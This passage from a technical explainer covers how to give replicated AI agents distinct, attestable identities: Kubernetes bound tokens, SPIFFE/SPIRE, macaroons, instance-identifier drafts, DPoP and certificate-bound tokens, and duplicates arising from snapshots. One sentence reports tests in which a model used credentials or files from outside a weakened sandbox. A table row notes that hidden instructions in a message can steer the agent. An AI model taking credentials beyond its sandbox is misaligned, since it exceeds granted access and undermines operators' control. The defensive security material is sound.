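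With this method, the kubelet uses its own credential to request a token for the replica. Agent-2 doesn't have to prove its identity, because Kubernetes has a record of assigning its Pod to that machine. The company still has to give each kubelet a first credential when its machine joins the cluster, but this is usually easier than giving one to each replica, since machines join much less often than Pods start. An attacker who takes over a machine can obtain tokens for every Pod on it, but not for Pods on other machines.

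### SPIFFE and SPIRE

Some companies run agents on several clusters or outside Kubernetes. SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity that works across such systems, and SPIRE is the main software that implements it. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://example.com/support-agent`. SPIRE puts it in a short-lived identity document, which can be a JWT or an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use. The JWT is a bearer token, while the certificate works only for a program that also holds the matching private key.

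SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. The project calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI. The support agent would get its identity as follows:

1. The company registers a rule with the server. The rule might give the identity above to any program that runs in the "production" namespace under the "support-agent" service account.
2. When the helper starts on a machine, it sends the server evidence about that machine, such as a statement about the virtual machine that the cloud provider has signed. The server verifies the evidence and gives the helper its own identity. This is node attestation.
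3. Agent-2 starts and connects to the helper through a local channel that only programs on the same machine can reach. It presents no credential. The helper asks the operating system which process opened the connection, and then asks the kubelet which Pod that process belongs to. This is workload attestation.
4. If the answers match the rule, agent-2 receives the identity. For a certificate, the helper creates a new key pair, has the server sign a certificate for it, and passes the certificate and the private key to agent-2.
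5. The helper obtains a new certificate before the old one expires. In the demonstration system that Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes, certificates last an hour and renew automatically.

Agent-2 can therefore start without any secret. It can't impersonate another process, because the helper relies on what the operating system reports, not on what agent-2 sends. An attacker who controls the operating system could falsify those reports and collect the identity of any program the rules allow on that machine. The server also has to trust whoever vouches for the machine. If there is no cloud provider to do this, an operator can give the helper a single-use code. This code is a secret that someone has to deliver, but only once per machine.

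The rule in step 1 matches all five replicas, so their certificates would all contain the same name, though each replica would have its own certificate and private key. Red Hat's demonstration also names identities after services, such as `agent-service`. SPIRE's rules can include a Pod's name, so a company that wanted separate names could register agent-0 to agent-4 individually.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that SPIRE needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. Prakash did not measure how long SPIRE takes, and proposes a competing protocol. But Red Hat's engineers also describe SPIRE as a system for long-lived programs that register at deployment, so they did not use it to identify individual users. A short startup delay hardly matters for five support replicas that run for days, but it could matter for a sub-agent that another agent launches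 for a minute's work.

### Deriving each token from a fleet token

Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let whoever holds a token make a more restricted version of it without contacting a server. A company could give one token for the whole fleet to the program that launches the replicas, which would then derive a separate token for each replica.

Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC. It takes a secret key and a message and produces a short signature, which nobody can compute without the key. Each signature in a macaroon serves as the key for the next one:

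```
S0 = HMAC(K, "support-fleet")
S1 = HMAC(S0, "replica = 3")
S2 = HMAC(S1, "expires = 2026-12-01T16:00Z")
```

The issuer shares a secret key, K, with the records service. The fleet token consists of the text "support-fleet" and the signature S0, which is HMAC(K, "support-fleet"). Each added restriction replaces the signature with HMAC(previous signature, added restriction). Agent-3's token consists of the same text, two restrictions and the resulting signature, S2, without S0 or S1.

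When agent-3 sends its token, the records service computes S0, S1 and S2 in turn from K and the text in the token. If its S2 matches the one it received, nobody has altered the restrictions, and the service then checks that each one holds. It can check the expiry time against its clock. It usually has no independent way to check "replica = 3", so that restriction mainly serves as a name for logs and rate limits.

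Agent-3 can't remove "replica = 3", because computing a signature without that restriction requires S0, which it can't derive from S2. It can add restrictions, for example to give a sub-agent a token that only allows reading records. It could also add "replica = 4", and the token, now with both numbers, would still have a valid signature. The service should reject such a token, because every restriction has to hold and no replica is both 3 and 4. If the service checked only the last number, it would log agent-3's requests under agent-4's name.

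The launcher establishes each replica's identity here, so it must keep the fleet token private and pass on only the derived tokens. If the fleet token were in the shared configuration and each replica added its own number at startup, agent-3 would hold S0 and could derive a token for any replica. The launcher still has to obtain the fleet token, so the first-credential problem remains, but only once for the fleet.

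The issuer and the records service need to store only K, no matter how many replicas there are. But the records service can also use K to create tokens, and Prakash criticises macaroons for making every verifier a potential forger. If the records service and a mail service shared K, an attacker who broke into the mail service could forge tokens for the records service. The company could use a different key for each service, but the launcher would then need a separate fleet token for each service.

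Public-key signatures avoid this problem because a service can check them without being able to create them. Prakash's protocol, AIP, uses them for chains of delegation. It builds on the Biscuit token format, in which whoever passes a token on adds a signed block that can narrow the permissions but not widen them. When an agent launches a short-lived sub-agent, it creates a key pair for the sub-agent and adds a block with narrower permissions and a lifetime of typically a few minutes. The parent agent vouches for the sub-agent, much as the launcher does with macaroons. Since the parent creates the private key, it could also sign as the sub-agent.

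Prakash built AIP in Python and Rust and measured both versions on one computer. A token with one delegation, as a launcher would make for a replica, was 832 bytes in Python and 940 in Rust, and took 0.18 and 0.29 milliseconds to check. Each further delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. With five delegations, the token was still under 2.5 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to check.

In another test, one agent delegated a task to a second, and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Averaged over ten runs, AIP accounted for 2.4 of about 2,750 milliseconds, or less than 0.1%. The measurements exclude network delays, such as the time a service needs to fetch an issuer's public key. Even so, AIP takes so little time compared with the language model that speed is probably not a reason to avoid derived tokens.

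Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds. The other two broke rules specific to AIP (a limit on the number of delegations and a requirement to state the purpose of each one), so the comparison was bound to favour AIP. None of the attacks involved one replica using another's valid token. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone does not prevent someone from copying and reusing it before it expires. AIP also has no working revocation system yet and relies on tokens expiring in under an hour.

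### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Who issues the token | Lifetime | What proves the replica's identity | What must be stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token with a gateway | The deployment command | Until an operator replaces it | The operator put the token in its container | A record of every token, preferably hashed, and the provider's real key, both at the gateway |
| Kubernetes bound token | The cluster's API server, at the kubelet's request | One hour in the example, with automatic renewal | Kubernetes' record of which Pod it assigned to which machine | The API server's signing key |
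| SPIRE identity document | The SPIRE server, through a helper on each machine | One hour in Red Hat's demonstration, with automatic renewal | Evidence about the machine and the running process | The registered rules and the server's signing key |
| Token derived from a fleet token | The launcher | Whatever the launcher adds as a restriction | The launcher gave it that token and no other | The key K at the issuer and the service, and the fleet token at the launcher |

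The support agent already runs as Pods, so bound tokens would probably take the least work. The company would add a few lines to the specification and make sure the agent re-reads the file. SPIRE makes more sense if the company also runs agents elsewhere and wants the same kind of identity for all of them. Derived tokens suit agents that launch many short-lived sub-agents, because the parent doesn't have to wait for a server each time.

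A company can also combine Kubernetes tokens with a gateway like cllama. Many outside services accept only their own API keys, so Agent-2 could present its Kubernetes token to the gateway, which would check it and forward the request with the service's API key. The gateway would then not need a record of random tokens, and the replicas' tokens would expire and renew automatically. For a few agents in containers on a single machine without Kubernetes, random tokens are probably enough.

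## What should a token name: the service, the ordinal or the running instance?

A company can give five replicas separate tokens and still put the same name in all of them, as happens when one SPIRE rule covers the whole support agent. Services usually log that name and attach permissions, rate limits and blocks to it, so the staff gain little from separate tokens if the names are identical.

The four main candidates for the name are the service (support-agent), the ordinal (agent-2), the process currently running under that ordinal, and the user session or task that the process is working on. The table compares them on what staff need from a name.

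| The token names | Can the log single out the actor? | Does the name survive a restart? | Can staff block the actor alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service | No, all five replicas look the same | Yes | No, a block stops all five |
| The ordinal | Only if staff also know which process held that place at the time | Yes | Yes, but the block also stops any replacement |
| The process | Yes | No, each new process gets a new name | Yes |
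| The session or task | Yes, down to the piece of work | Only if the platform can resume the session under the same name | Yes, and the replica's other sessions continue |

None of these names suits every purpose. A name that survives a restart is convenient for permissions, because the records service's rules don't need rewriting whenever a Pod restarts. It is a drawback in a log, because the processes from before and after the restart appear under the same name.

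The choice between the process and the session matters when a replica does several things at once. Suppose agent-2 is talking to 20 customers, and a message from one of them leads it to delete other people's records. If the token names the process, the staff can trace the deletions to agent-2, but blocking that token also cuts off the other 19 customers. If the token names the session, they can find the conversation and block only that. But the replica then needs a token for each conversation and has to use the right one for every request. A bug that mixes them up would make one customer's deletions look like another's.

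### When a new process takes over as agent-2

The trouble with ordinals appears when Kubernetes replaces a Pod:

1. At 14:02, agent-2 deletes 400 customer records.
2. At 14:10, the staff notice and delete its Pod.
3. At 14:11, Kubernetes starts a new Pod in the same place, also called agent-2.
4. At 14:20, the staff tell the records service to refuse all requests from agent-2, to be on the safe side.

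The block stops only the new process, which has deleted nothing. Anyone who later searches the log for agent-2 will find 400 deletions, nine minutes of ordinary lookups and a series of refused requests, all under one name. If they examine the memory of the current agent-2 to find out why the records were deleted, they will be examining a process that didn't delete them.

The staff can sometimes work this out from the times if they recorded when each Pod started and stopped. But the records service may keep accepting the old Pod's token until it expires, so if someone has copied that token, their requests at 14:15 will appear under the same name as the new process's.

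Adding a unique identifier for the instance solves this. Here the log also contains the first four characters of each Pod's UID:

```
time      replica  instance  request
14:02:11  agent-2  7d1e      DELETE /customers/4417
14:15:30  agent-2  e4b8      GET /customers/3054
14:15:31  agent-2  7d1e      GET /customers/2210
```

The first two lines come from different processes. The third shows someone using the old Pod's token five minutes after the staff deleted the Pod. The staff could not have seen this from the ordinal, and they can now block 7d1e without blocking e4b8. Kubernetes' bound tokens already contain both the Pod's name and its UID, so a company that uses them only has to make the records service log and check both.

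Reusing a name can also pass on permissions. Suppose the staff let agent-4 merge customer accounts for a week, then reduce the set to three replicas and forget the exception. When they expand the set again months later, the new agent-4 can merge accounts too. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), an IETF draft on names for running software, warns that reassigning a name to something unrelated can lead to excessive privileges or confused audit trails. The draft doesn't forbid ordinals, because an operator may decide that the old and new agent-4 are the same workload.

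Sometimes the staff do want to block the ordinal. A StatefulSet can attach the old Pod's disk to its replacement, so if a corrupted file on that disk caused the deletions, the new agent-2 will probably repeat them. Blocking only 7d1e would not prevent that. If the token contains both names, the staff can choose which to block.

### Does every replica need its own SPIFFE identity?

SPIFFE allows a separate name for each replica, but common Kubernetes setups don't provide one. Istio, which manages connections between programs in a cluster, builds a program's SPIFFE name from its service account, as Christian Posta explains in *Agent Identity and Access Management*. Posta works for Solo.io, which sells networking software for cloud systems. In Posta's example, four replicas of a trading agent share one service account, so all four are called `spiffe://acme-bank.com/ns/trading/sa/trading-agent-sa`.

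Posta thinks this works well for web services and other programs whose copies are interchangeable, but not for agents, whose copies can behave differently. Posta imagines that one of the four trading agents starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. The purchases are within its permissions, but the other three replicas are doing something different. Auditors will want to know which replica bought the cryptocurrency and why, and they can't learn either from the shared name. Posta therefore wants each replica to have its own name, such as the shared name followed by `/instance/001`. If the platform later gave 001 to a replacement, this name would have the same problem as an ordinal.

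Diagrid, which sells a platform for running agents, takes the opposite approach. Its article *Securing AI Agents* (Sajid, 2026) recommends giving an agent one name, such as `spiffe://prod.example.com/agents/billing-agent`, that stays the same when the agent restarts, moves to another machine or grows to ten replicas. The platform team lists the databases and services the agent may reach under that name, and the platform refuses everything else. Nobody has to edit the list when the number of replicas changes. The article also counts immediate revocation as a benefit, but revoking a name that ten replicas share stops all ten.

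Replicas that share a name can still be told apart, because each has its own certificate. A service could log the certificate's serial number and block it. But the certificates in Sajid's account change every few minutes or hours, so the staff would need the issuer's records to connect a serial number with a replica, and a block would last only until the next renewal.

The standards don't settle the dispute. SPIFFE's documentation defines a workload as software with one configuration and one purpose, which may run as several instances that all perform the same task. The five support replicas seem to fit this definition, although Posta could reply that they don't perform the task in the same way. Rosomakho and Salowey let the issuer decide whether a name refers to one instance or to many. They say instances may share a name when the operator means to treat them as the same workload for authentication,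 authorization and auditing. This is difficult to apply to agents because a company may want to treat its five replicas as one workload for authorization but as five for auditing.

Posta acknowledges that separate names make permissions harder to write, since some of the names don't exist until a replica starts. The company could write one rule that covers every name beginning with `spiffe://example.com/support-agent`, but that rule would also admit a program called `support-agent-test`. Rosomakho and Salowey advise against matching only the start of a name unless a policy explicitly provides for it.

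Solo.io's later article, *What 'is' Agent Identity?*, resolves most of this by using two identities: one for the class of agent, which is used to set permissions, and one for the particular instance, which is used to attribute actions. An instance may have fewer permissions than its class but never more. For example, support agents as a class may be allowed to read and delete any customer's record. If a customer allows a session only to read their own record, that instance may read only that record and may not delete any.

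This keeps the advantage of Sajid's approach, since permissions refer to a stable name, and also gives Posta's auditors the name of the replica. However, services have to handle two names, and if a service logs only the class, its logs still won't show which replica acted.

### Rules for an instance identifier

An instance identifier is useful only if whoever assigns it does so carefully. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, an individual proposal to the IETF, sets out rules for this. A trusted system called the attester, usually the control software of the platform that runs the agents, assigns each instance an `agent_instance_id`. The rules are:

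- No two instances that the attester vouches for may have the same identifier, even if they belong to different applications.
- An instance must keep its identifier for its whole lifetime.
- The attester must not give an identifier to another instance while the first is active or while the identifier still matters for an audit.
- The attester must not compute the identifier from the instance's cryptographic key.

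McGuinness also recommends identifiers that look like web addresses under the attester's domain, such as `https://attester.example.com/instances/sess-9f2c`. This prevents two attesters from using the same identifier by accident and shows an investigator which attester to consult about it.

The third rule excludes a bare ordinal like agent-2. If an attester reassigns an identifier, log entries from two instances have the same identifier, and a revocation meant for the old instance can apply to the new one. The easiest way to avoid this is to generate a long random identifier for each instance and never reuse it.

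McGuinness's proposal keeps an instance's identifier separate from its key. Each instance proves that it holds a private key, so a service could use a hash of the matching public key as the instance's name, and nobody would have to assign names. But the name would then change whenever the instance changed its key, for example when it moved to another machine or as a routine precaution. The same instance would appear in the log under a new name, and the service would no longer connect it with its earlier requests. A misbehaving instance could also escape a block on its old name by changing its key. McGuinness points out that a service can still see the key in the token, so it loses nothing when the identifier is separate.

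An attester can also make the opposite mistake and give many instances the same identifier, which McGuinness calls a pool identifier. If the attester labels all five support replicas `instances/support-pool`, every token still has a valid signature and a properly formed identifier. But the company has the same problems as with a shared token, and its logs now misleadingly appear to name individual instances.

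The authorization server can't detect either mistake from the tokens alone. It can check that the attester signed an identifier, but not that the attester gave it to only one instance. McGuinness recommends that companies use only attesters whose practices they have audited. A service might also flag an identifier that keeps arriving with several different keys at once, though an instance that has just changed its key could briefly look the same.

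Unique identifiers reduce privacy because each service can link all the requests it receives from an instance for as long as the instance runs. If an agent works for one person for months under the same identifier, the identifier becomes a pseudonym for that person, and services that cooperate could combine their records. McGuinness therefore suggests ending an instance when its task or session ends.

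### What the IETF's draft on AI agents means by "agent"

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, explains how to apply existing standards to agents. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, has since adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The July 2026 version requires every agent to have exactly one identifier, of the kind Rosomakho and Salowey define, and places it in the access token's `client_id`.

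This rule does not make clear whether the five support replicas are one agent or five. In one draft, Kasselman, Rosomakho and colleagues define an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools until it finishes. In another, Rosomakho and Salowey define a workload as software that may have one or more running instances. Together, the definitions let the company treat the five replicas as one agent with a shared identifier or as five separate agents.

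The draft requires audit records to contain the agent's identifier, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests. If the five replicas count as one agent, the company can meet this requirement without recording which replica made a request. Staff might still find out by searching the replicas' own logs for the linking identifier, if the replicas recorded it.

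If each replica counts as an agent, each needs its own `client_id`, and the authorization server has to recognise it as a separate client. This is feasible because the draft mentions ways for clients to register or supply their details automatically, but the server then has to keep track of replicas as they start and stop. McGuinness avoids the problem by using one `client_id` for the whole platform and putting the instance's identifier in a separate part of the token.

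The working group discussed the definition of an agent before it adopted the draft. According to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman argued in June that agents are workloads and that, since AI is software, nobody needs to start from scratch. A group chair, speaking personally, replied that it would be tricky to separate the cases the draft fits from those it doesn't, and asked what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload".

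### What the cloud platforms name

An agent looks least like an ordinary workload when it moves between machines. *What 'is' Agent Identity?* describes agent substrate, a Google project that keeps a pool of Pods ready and loads agents into them on demand. Agent substrate saves an idle agent's memory and gives its Pod to another agent. The first agent may later resume in a different Pod.

A Pod's UID is then a poor name for an agent. If agent A runs in Pod 1 in the morning and Pod 2 in the afternoon, while agent B takes over Pod 1, A's requests appear in the log under two UIDs, one of which also covers B's requests. The Pods' SPIFFE name doesn't identify the agent either, because it names only the pool. The article therefore proposes that each agent keep its own identifier wherever it runs, and that agent substrate record which Pod the agent occupies.

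According to the article, a company that controls the infrastructure can use a workload's identity as the agent's identity if three conditions hold: each workload corresponds to one agent, a registry records which agent is running where, and the agent keeps its identity when it restarts or moves. The support agent's five Pods would meet the first condition only if the company counted each replica as a separate agent.

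Amazon and Microsoft both separate an agent's identity from the machine it runs on. In Amazon's AgentCore, an agent runs in a small virtual machine. The platform may replace that machine after 15 minutes without activity, but the agent's identifier, an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), stays the same. Amazon calls this a "workload identity", although it identifies the agent and not the virtual machine. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent a special kind of software account in Entra, Microsoft's login system. The account can be linked to a workload identity but is separate from it.

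The table below is based on Solo.io's descriptions of these products. It also includes kagent, an open-source project that Solo.io contributes to. Kagent runs each agent as a Kubernetes Deployment.

| Platform | What the identity names | Does it distinguish copies running at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AgentCore | The deployed agent, whichever virtual machine it runs in | No |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The agent's account in Entra | Only if each copy has its own account |
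| Google's agent substrate | One running or suspended agent, under the article's proposal | Yes |
| kagent | The agent's Deployment | No, its replicas share the name |

A company that runs its support agent on AgentCore therefore can't identify a faulty copy from the ARN alone. It also has to record the session or virtual machine and pass that identifier to any outside service whose logs should show it. The stable name is still convenient for permissions, as in Sajid's approach.

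### Counting agents for liability

Courts may also have to decide which agent did what. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, opens with an invented FBI investigation involving agents built on Claude and Qwen, Amazon's Alexa, and a network mapping service with AIs of its own. The reader has to count the AI actors. Some of them might count as 18 separate agents, because each has its own tasks and memory. Agents that use different companies' models might still count as one if they work together closely enough.

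The paper uses "thin" identity to mean the connection between an AI's actions and its human principals, the people or organisations behind it. A court has to distinguish the AIs from one another before it assigns responsibility, or it might blame one principal for what another's AI did.

This requirement is weaker than what an operator needs. All five support replicas act for the same company, so a log that names only the service is enough to link the deletions to that company. To repair agent-2, the staff need to know that it was responsible, but a customer who sues over a deleted record may not need to know that.

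The name matters more to a court when one platform works for many clients. Suppose a vendor's replica handles requests for two firms in the same minute, and one request deletes a third party's data. The court can't tell which firm the replica was acting for from the name of the service or process, but it can from the name of the session if the vendor kept a record of whose session it was. McGuinness's proposal puts that link in the token itself. In its example, an assistant updates a project tracker for a user named Alice, and the token names both Alice and the session.

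*How to Count AIs* also asks which developers, if any, should answer for which of their AIs' actions. Under McGuinness's proposal, a token can also name the agent's main model, which might help identify the developer. But an agent may send some of its work to other models without any change to the token, and the model's name often comes from the platform itself. If the platform is a party to the dispute, a court would probably want other evidence.

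## What happens when a replica's token is stolen or copied?

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so anyone who copies agent-2's token can make requests that the records service will log under agent-2's name.

Suppose a thief finds agent-2's token in a debugging file and uses it to delete 400 records. The log wrongly attributes the deletions to agent-2, listing its correct Pod name and UID, so the staff stop agent-2 and spend a day searching its memory for the cause. If the five replicas had shared a token, the log would not have identified any of them, and the staff would have known to look further.

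If thieves were behind 10 of 100 incidents, staff who trusted the log would blame the right replica 90 times and an innocent one 10 times, and the entries would look the same in both cases. Separate tokens are still better than a shared one, since revoking agent-2's token stops the thief too. But if the staff think agent-2 malfunctioned, they may just restart it, and the thief can take its next token from the same file.

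An AI agent can also steal a token. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

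Tokens can leak even when connections are encrypted. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read servers' memory. A client also has to show its token to every service it calls, and a compromised service can try the token on other services. The audience claim prevents this if each token is for one service only, but Fett and colleagues say many companies have found such tokens too cumbersome to manage.

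### How DPoP ties a token to a key

DPoP, which the IETF published as RFC 9449, is one way to make a sender-constrained token. For agent-2 it works like this:

1. When agent-2 starts, it generates a key pair. It keeps the private key to itself, ideally in hardware that can sign with the key but never releases it.
2. Agent-2 asks the authorization server for an access token and attaches a DPoP proof. This is a small JWT that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
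3. The authorization server checks the proof and computes the public key's thumbprint, which is a SHA-256 hash. It puts the thumbprint in the access token.
4. Agent-2 signs a new proof for every request to the records service and sends it along with the token.
5. The records service checks the token as usual, then checks the proof and compares its public key with the thumbprint in the token.

The request from the first section would now look like this:

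```
DELETE /customers/4417 HTTP/1.1
Host: records.example.com
Authorization: DPoP (access token)
DPoP: (proof)
```

The access token has one new claim, `cnf` (confirmation), which holds the thumbprint. Here are that claim and the decoded contents of the proof, with long values shortened:

```
In the access token:
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }

In the proof's header:
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
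  "jwk": { the public key }

In the proof's body:
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "DELETE",
  "htu": "https://records.example.com/customers/4417",
  "iat": 1796137931,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2..."
```

The proof contains a unique identifier (`jti`), the request's method (`htm`) and address (`htu`), the time of signing (`iat`) and a hash of the access token (`ath`). The hash matters if agent-2 holds several tokens under one key, such as one for each customer. Without it, someone who captured a proof made for one customer's token could send it with another customer's token.

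Fett and colleagues require the receiving server to make twelve checks. About half concern the format, such as whether the request has exactly one DPoP header and whether the client has put its private key in the proof by mistake. The others establish that:

- the signature matches the public key in the proof;
- the method and address match the actual request;
- the proof is recent, preferably no more than seconds or minutes old;
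- the proof contains the server's latest nonce, an unpredictable value that the server can ask clients to include;
- `ath` matches the token, and the public key matches the token's thumbprint.

A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof with agent-2's key. The thief can sign one with another key, but that key's thumbprint won't match the one in the token.

This protects the replicas from each other only if each has its own key. If the company puts one private key in the configuration that all five start from, agent-3 can sign proofs for agent-2's token.

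Refresh tokens leave a similar gap. DPoP ties a refresh token to the key only for public clients. Clients that can keep a credential secret must authenticate when they renew, which Fett and colleagues consider sufficient. But if all five replicas share a client credential, agent-3 could present agent-2's refresh token and receive an access token tied to its own key.

### Copied proofs and borrowed keys

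Someone who captures a whole request has both the token and a valid proof, so they can repeat the same method at the same address until the proof is too old. Repeating a deletion does little harm, but repeating a refund might pay it twice. The service can prevent this by storing each `jti` and rejecting repeats. Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always feasible, for example when several servers behind one address have no shared memory.

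The proof doesn't cover the request body or anything after a question mark in the address, so a proof for `GET /customers?id=4417` is also valid for `GET /customers?id=4418`. To exploit this, an attacker has to intercept the request or reuse its proof at a service that doesn't track `jti`. Fett and colleagues left these parts of the request out to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect them.

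An attacker who briefly controls the client can also sign proofs with future dates and use them later from another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and uses them elsewhere to avoid the bank's audit controls. The proofs then no longer show that the sender has the key. Nonces chosen by the server prevent this because nobody can sign a nonce before the server has chosen it. A new nonce can require an extra exchange of messages, unless the server included it in its previous reply. Short-lived tokens also help, since nobody can compute `ath` for a token that doesn't exist yet.

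DPoP doesn't protect agent-2 from a program on the same machine that can use its key. Even if the hardware never releases the key, the program can have the hardware sign proofs for as long as agent-2 is online. The program may also be able to request new tokens tied to its own key, and those tokens would keep working after agent-2 stops. Coding agents are particularly exposed because they often run commands and install software on the machine that holds their credentials.

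### Certificate-bound tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses the connection itself to prove possession of the key. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a client opens an encrypted connection. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the access token. The records service compares this hash with a hash of the certificate on the connection and returns 401 and `invalid_token` if they differ.

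This suits replicas that already have certificates from SPIRE. Agent-2 doesn't have to sign each request separately, and the connection protects the whole message, including the body. But a token stops working when the certificate changes. With the hourly certificates in Red Hat's demonstration, agent-2 would need a new access token after every renewal.

Many companies also end encrypted connections at a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The records service behind it then receives the details of agent-2's certificate only if the load balancer passes them on. Campbell and colleagues leave it to the company to do this securely.

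The table shows what an attacker can do with each kind of token.

| The attacker | Plain bearer token | DPoP | Certificate-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the token from a log | Can use it until it expires or someone revokes it | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| Controls one service and tries the token at another | Succeeds if the other service accepts the audience | Fails | Fails |
| Copies a complete request | Can use the token freely | Can briefly repeat the same method and address, unless the service tracks `jti` | Can't repeat it without the key |
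| Runs a program that can use agent-2's key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Hides instructions in a message that agent-2 reads | May succeed | May succeed | May succeed |

In the last case, agent-2 sends the harmful request with its own token and key. The log correctly lists agent-2 as the sender, but the staff have to find the message to learn why it acted.

### Why a key is not a name

The thumbprint in agent-2's token shows that a series of requests came from whoever holds one particular key, but not who that is. Any program can generate a key pair, and McGuinness points out that DPoP cannot establish that a key belongs to a genuine replica of the support agent. An investigator who finds `0ZcOCORZ...` in a log needs a table that matches thumbprints to replicas, and McGuinness says that no such table exists for short-lived instances that generate new keys when they start. Staff who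 want to block a compromised replica by its key need the same table to find out which key it holds.

McGuinness's argument is too pessimistic for a company that runs its own authorization server. If agent-2 presents its Kubernetes token to get an access token, the server receives the Pod's name and UID together with the public key, so it only has to record them to create the missing table. The argument is stronger for outside services and for investigators at other companies, who don't have access to that record.

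McGuinness concludes that a token needs a name, an attestation and a key. If the token has a name but no attestation, agent-3 may have obtained it by claiming to be agent-2. If it has an attested name but no key, the name was correct when the server issued the token, but a thief may be using the token now. If it has an attested key but no name, the service can tell that a genuine replica is calling but not which one.

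A SPIRE certificate provides all three, but only on the connection that agent-2 opens. If the records service calls a second service on agent-2's behalf, the second service sees the records service's certificate. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, therefore puts the instance's name in the token. A trusted issuer such as SPIRE signs a short-lived statement that names the instance and its application. The authorization server checks the statement and issues a token that works only with that instance's key, which rules out plain bearer tokens.

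### When a plain bearer token is enough

Plain bearer tokens are much simpler to use than DPoP. A client only has to add one line to its request, and most services that use OAuth accept them. With DPoP, agent-2 has to sign a new proof even when it retries a failed request, because a service that tracks `jti` would reject the old one. Fett and colleagues warn that clients with frequent network errors may have further trouble if a service enforces nonces strictly.

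DPoP also protects a token only at services that support it. Fett and colleagues expect a service that knows only bearer tokens to ignore the thumbprint and accept a DPoP token without proof. A company can therefore introduce DPoP one service at a time, but a stolen token will still work at services that don't yet support it.

Short token lifetimes provide part of the same protection with less work. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes to use it, enough for 18,000 requests at ten a second. With a five-minute token, the average falls to two and a half minutes, or 1,500 requests. A shorter lifetime helps less if the thief can copy each new token. All 1,500 requests will also still appear in the log under agent-2.

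A closed network also helps. If the records service accepts connections only from inside the company's cluster, an outsider who finds agent-2's token can't use it without breaking into the cluster. But the other four replicas are inside the cluster, so they could still use the token and make agent-2 appear responsible.

For a support agent that calls only the company's own records service, plain tokens that last a few minutes are probably enough to limit the damage from a leak. DPoP or certificates are worth the extra work if agent-2 sends its tokens to outside services, or if the company needs to rely on its logs to tell one replica from another.

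### Two instances from one snapshot

A token can also end up in two places without theft. Cloud platforms often run programs in small virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Because starting one from scratch can be slow, a platform may start it once, save a snapshot of its memory and restore copies from that snapshot, including any token the memory held. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes this for Amazon's Lambda service, where loading and initializing a customer's code often took up to a minute, while restoring a snapshot could take as little as four milliseconds.

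If agent-2 already has its token when the platform takes the snapshot, every restored copy has the same token. DPoP can't distinguish the copies, because each also has the private key and can sign valid proofs. The records service receives correctly signed requests from two instances and logs both as agent-2. This can happen without either instance doing anything wrong, and neither instance's memory contains evidence that the other exists.

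The copies may also generate the same "random" values. Most programs compute a series of random numbers from a random starting value, called a seed, rather than fetching every number from the operating system. Two copies with the same seed and the same position in the series will produce the same numbers next. Brooker and colleagues warn that this leads to duplicate request identifiers and misleading logs. Under DPoP, both copies might use the same `jti`. A service that tracks `jti` would reject the second request to the same address as a replay, but other services wouldn't detect the duplicate.

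The consequences can be worse for the key itself. ES256, the signature method in the example above, needs a fresh secret number k for every signature. Suppose both copies use the same k to sign different proofs with the private key d. Let h1 and h2 be the hashes of the two proofs. Each signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and r is the same in both because it depends only on k. Anyone who sees both signatures can then calculate the private key (all arithmetic is modulo a fixed, public number):

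```
s1 = (h1 + r·d) / k
s2 = (h2 + r·d) / k

k  = (h1 − h2) / (s1 − s2)
d  = (s1·k − h1) / r
```

The records service receives both proofs, so an attacker who broke into it could work out agent-2's key. Many signing libraries avoid this by deriving k from the private key and the message, which gives a different k for each proof.

The simplest remedy is to take the snapshot before agent-2 has a token or a key, and let each copy obtain its own after it starts. Each copy also needs a new random seed before it generates a key pair, or both may generate the same one. Reseeding is fast. Brooker and colleagues measured it at 11 microseconds with randomness from the operating system and 0.6 microseconds with randomness from the processor.

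Brooker and colleagues describe two ways to deal with the copied values if the snapshot has to come later. A program can mark parts of its memory, such as those holding keys and seeds, for the operating system to erase before the snapshot. Alternatively, the platform can give the virtual machine a generation identifier that changes whenever someone restores or clones it. Programs that check this identifier can replace their seeds when it changes, and agent-2 could use the same signal to request a new token.

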